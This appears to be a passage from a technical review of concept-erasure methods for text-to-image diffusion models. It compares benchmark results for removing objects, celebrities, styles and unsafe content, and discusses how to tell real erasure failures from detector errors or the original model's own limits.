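When only one object had to be erased, there was usually little room for improvement. Pham and colleagues tested both kinds of training with five methods on two objects, the cassette player and the garbage truck. In eight of the ten comparisons, training on the name already gave an ESR-5 of at least 93%, and variety changed it by between −4 and +6 percentage points. The two exceptions were both for the garbage truck, where ACE rose from 87% to 100% and AGE, the method from *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, rose from 58% to 100%.

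Erasing five objects at once was harder. These are the ESR-5 scores for four of the methods at each level, with 500 test prompts per level. AP is a method that searches for the concepts that most need protection during training.

| Method | Training | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | name only | 93.4% | 64.4% | 77.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| ESD | varied | 69.2% | 86.4% | 85.4% | 81.0% | 88.6% |
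| AP | name only | 96.6% | 76.2% | 87.8% | 75.4% | 78.6% |
| AP | varied | 69.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 81.4% | 89.8% |
| AGE | name only | 81.4% | 57.2% | 68.2% | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| AGE | varied | 96.2% | 94.6% | 98.4% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| UCE | name only | 86.4% | 86.0% | 87.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| UCE | varied | 87.6% | 90.8% | 90.0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |

With name-only training, ESD, AP and AGE lost between 20 and 29 points as soon as the prompt put the object in a scene. Their scores did not fall steadily as the scenes became more complex, so the presence of a scene seems to matter more than its complexity.

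Varied training largely closed this gap, but ESD and AP now failed on about 30% of the bare-name prompts. AP's average score over all levels barely changed, from 82.9% with name-only training to 83.6% with varied training, even though the two versions fail on quite different requests. Including the bare name among the training prompts might fix the bare-name failures.

Levels 2 to 4 give the fairest comparison, because level 0 resembles the prompts used in name-only training and level 1 resembles those used in varied training. On levels 2 to 4, variety improved ESD by 12 points on average and AP by 6. UCE improved by only 1 point, but it has no training loop, so instead of giving it scenes, Pham and colleagues mixed a tiny share of related embeddings, such as that of "a device", into the target's embedding. In a separate test on celebrities, mixing in random noise removed the targets equally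 well and did less damage to other people's faces.

Mario fits the expected pattern less well. A vision-language model scored how closely each image resembled him, from 0 to 100. For ESD with name-only training, the score was 9.8 for "A photo of Mario" but 0.8 at level 1. It then rose to 4.4 at level 2, 17.9 at level 3 and 48.5 on the indirect prompt. Varied training cut the level 3 score to 6.0 but raised the indirect prompt's score to 59.1. Training on the name in many contexts evidently doesn't extend the removal to descriptions that omit the name.

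### What sharing the scene contributes

Varied training also affected retention, which Pham and colleagues measured on images of five other objects. They counted the share of images for which the classifier's top five predictions included the right label, and the original model scored 96.1%. After the five-object erasure, varied training raised retention from 63% to 91% for ESD and from 78% to 92% for AP. But it lowered retention from 94% to 76% for AGE, from 75% to 57% for ACE, and slightly for UCE. AGE's large gain in removal may therefore come partly from stronger erasure rather than better handling of scenes.

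One comparison separates the effect of variety from the effect of pairing. In a third version of the training, the source prompts had varied contexts but the anchor stood alone:

| Training prompts | ESD removal | ESD retention | AP removal | AP retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 75.4% | 63.4% | 82.9% | 78.0% |
| Contexts with the target only | 95.8% | 48.4% | 95.7% | 63.6% |
| Same contexts with target and anchor | 82.1% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 92.2% |

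When the edited prompt omits the scene, the model learns to discard the scene along with the target, so it loses more of both the target and everything else. Keeping the scene in both prompts preserves far more of the model's other abilities but removes somewhat less of the target. This is good evidence that training pairs should share a scene. *ActErase*'s instructions don't include this requirement.

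Too much detail in the training prompts can make erasure less effective. When the researchers erased Henry Cavill with ESD, contexts up to level 3 gave good results, but level 4 contexts weakened the erasure. They suggest that the bridge, the dawn and the second man in the level 4 contexts dilute the signal that identifies him. Training on 5 prompts worked about as well as training on 50.

### Many scenes in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark

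Moon and colleagues built a broad benchmark instead of one with levels of complexity. It appeared in October 2024 and at the ICCV conference in 2025, and it covers 33 targets: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters and three kinds of unsafe content. For each target, a small Llama model lists 15 attributes, such as environment, action, accessories and posture for Pikachu, and writes prompts for random combinations of one to three of them. For example, combining "accessories", "posture" and "position" produced a prompt describing Pikachu on its hind legs, sheltering from the rain under a small umbrella. For unsafe content, the researchers used a version of Llama modified not to refuse.

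Fifteen attributes give 575 combinations (15 single attributes, 105 pairs and 455 triples). If 10,000 prompts are spread evenly over them, each combination gets about 17 prompts, and 79% of the prompts combine three attributes. The real variety is smaller because some attributes overlap. For example, Ariana Grande's list has both "environment" and "surroundings", and both "posture" and "body language". Translations of 1,000 prompts into five languages and 1,000 adversarial prompts bring the total to 16,000 per target.

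The next table gives averages over the target categories. "Rest of the prompt" is the share of other physical things in the prompt, excluding unsafe content, that a judge found in the image. "Related words" is the share of images that show what was requested when the prompt is just "a photo of" and a word close to the target.

| Model | Target still present | Rest of the prompt | Related words |
|---|---|---|---|
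| Original (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 64.9% | 56.4% | 59.2% |
| SLD | 22.8% | 56.9% | 50.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 60.1% | 52.8% |
| ESD | 14.3% | 54.8% | 26.0% |
| UCE | 25.0% | 57.7% | 53.5% |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 50.8% | 13.1% |
| Receler | 8.6% | 49.7% | 31.6% |
| MACE | 14.8% | 56.6% | 30.6% |

No method did best at everything. Receler removed the most but kept the least of the rest of the prompt. After it removed Pikachu, the number of images in which the model drew a banana fell from eight out of ten to one.

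Results also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Every method left a celebrity's face in fewer than 10% of images, and UCE in only 0.1%. ESD, UCE, Receler and MACE left characters in 5% or less. Erasing a concept by name can therefore work well in full scenes when the target is one person or character and the prompt uses the name. But UCE left artists' styles in 36% of images and unsafe content in 60%, barely below the original model's 65% for unsafe content. The prompt's language can also matter. Concept Ablation left celebrities in 2% of images from English prompts but 13% from translated ones.

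Moon and colleagues know how many attributes went into each prompt, so they could have compared prompts built from one attribute with those built from three. Their published scores combine prompts with different numbers of attributes, so the benchmark measures how often an erasure fails across many scenes but not whether complexity makes it fail.

### A red car after "car" is erased

SEE, a benchmark from August 2025, has a cleaner scale of complexity but much simpler prompts. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* and built it from templates, without a language model. They took 79 everyday objects and added a size, a colour and a material, each with three values or none. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, or 5,056 in total. After "car" is erased, the generator should also fail to produce a "red car" or a "small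 red wooden car". Each step adds one word and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, but none of the prompts includes a setting or an action.

Before erasure, a CLIP classifier found the requested object in 92.7% of images. Afterwards, it still found the erased object in 23% to 34%, depending on the method. Erasure failed more often as the prompts moved further from the object's bare name. For "cup", the four methods with published scores left the object in fewer than 10% of images. Retention also fell, from 92% to between 53% and 67%.

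SEE also tests whether erasing a broad category removes its members. After UCE erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their coloured variants still produced a vehicle 94% of the time. Whether such results count as failures depends on the purpose of the erasure. Wang and colleagues' study of horses and dogs counted a labrador that survived the erasure of "dog" as successful retention, whereas SEE would count it as a failure.

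Another test places the target beside a second object, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant". When Saha and colleagues erased the couch, the plant could take on its colour. Across all targets, the second object had the target's attribute in 35% of the original model's images and in 52% to 61% after erasure. The effect was largest for size, but that measurement is doubtful because when a large couch disappears from beside a donut, the donut may look large only because it fills more of the picture.

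In October 2026, Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, reported much lower failure rates on SEE. Their method, HGSS, extends an earlier one called Semantic Surgery, and both edit the prompt's embedding without changing the model's weights. HGSS looks words up in WordNet, a database of word relations, so it knows that a poodle is a mammal, and an extra rule prevents it from treating a baseball bat as one. It then adjusts the embedding during sampling to keep attributes with the right objects. The table shows how often each unwanted result appeared:

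| Model | Target requested alone | Member of an erased category | Target beside another object | Attribute on the other object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 84.3% | 31.6% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 83.5% | 24.4% | 57.3% |
| Semantic Surgery | 25.3% | 29.5% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| HGSS | 8.1% | 10.0% | 41.4% | 38.3% |

HGSS improved on every earlier method in three of the four columns. But adding a second object to the prompt raised its failure rate from 8% to 41%, while UCE and RECE, which change the weights, hardly got worse. A test with one object per prompt would not have shown this.

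HGSS's retention score was 30%, close to Semantic Surgery's 31%. Dai and colleagues warn against comparing these scores with the 53% to 67% of the other methods, because they used a different procedure to build the set of objects to retain. They give no score for the original model on the new set, so the 30% could reflect serious damage or a harder test.

### Three explanations of a failure

A poor result in a complex scene can mean that the erasure did not generalise, that the detector erred, or that the original model could not draw the scene. Different controls test each one:

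| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model could not draw the scene | Run it on the same prompts and seeds, level by level | The target or other requested things are missing before erasure |
| Detector erred | Have people label a sample from each level and each model | Their labels and the detector's disagree, especially at higher levels |
| Erasure did not generalise | Calculate the removal rate by level from the checked images | It falls although the original model still draws the target |

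The original model's limits can make an erasure look worse or better than it is. In Moon and colleagues' tests, the original model drew only 56% of the things in the prompt other than the target, so Receler's 50% is a loss of about 7 points. If the original model also leaves out the target, the erasure is wrongly credited with removing it.

In SEE, Saha and colleagues list the fork among the easiest objects to erase and the car among the hardest. But the original model drew a recognisable fork in only 37% of images, compared with 95% for the car. UCE left the fork in 9.5% of images and the car in 34.5%, so it removed 75% of the forks and 64% of the cars. These shares differ much less than the raw scores do. SPM, however, did remove a much larger share of the forks (43%) than of the cars (15%).

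Pham and colleagues used a recognition model to check that their training prompts produced the target, but they did not filter the test prompts this way. They report the original model's ESR-5 only for all levels combined. For the five objects it is exactly zero, which is hard to reconcile with the separate scores of 6.8% for the cassette player and 3.4% for the garbage truck, two of those five objects.

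UCE's results are difficult to interpret without scores for each level. With name-only training, its success rose from 86% at level 0 to 93% at level 4, where the object is far from the camera. The erasure seems unlikely to work better at a distance. The classifier may overlook small objects, or the original model may often leave them out. Labelling some of the original model's long-range images by hand would show which explanation is right.

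Detector errors can also make the original model look less capable than it is. Moon and colleagues' judge recognised 83.2% of the character images in a separate check and gave false alarms on 1.5% of the others. Correcting for these rates, as for the four cells, turns the original model's 68.3% for characters into

(0.683 − 0.015) / (0.832 − 0.015) = 0.82

The same calculation for styles changes 64% to 76%. These estimates are rough because the judge's error rates may differ on the benchmark's own images. For celebrities, the benchmark uses a specialised face detector that is reportedly 98% accurate, so the original model probably scored 63% because many of its images had no recognisable face, rather than because of detector errors.

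As a partial safeguard, the judge receives three images that the original model generated from the same prompt. It must answer "wrong" instead of "yes" or "no" if none of them clearly shows the target. A tester should leave these cases out of the score, since counting them as clean would attribute the original model's omissions to the erasure.

Comparing two erased models on the same prompts gives the best evidence that an erasure failed to generalise. At level 1, ESD's success rose from 64% with name-only training to 86% with varied training. Both versions came from the same original model and the same classifier scored both, so the original model and the classifier are unlikely to explain the gap. The drop from 93% to 64% between levels 0 and 1 is weaker evidence, because the prompts also changed.

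Comparisons between levels would be fairer if the tester built each scene up in steps, for example from "a church" to "a church beside a river" to "a church beside a river at dusk, with two cyclists on the bridge". If the prompts are split by scene, each series has to stay on one side of the split. Dropping the prompts that the original model can't draw, as *Mosaic* does, would remove more complex prompts than simple ones, so the tester should either drop the whole series when any of its prompts fails or report how many prompts remain at each level.
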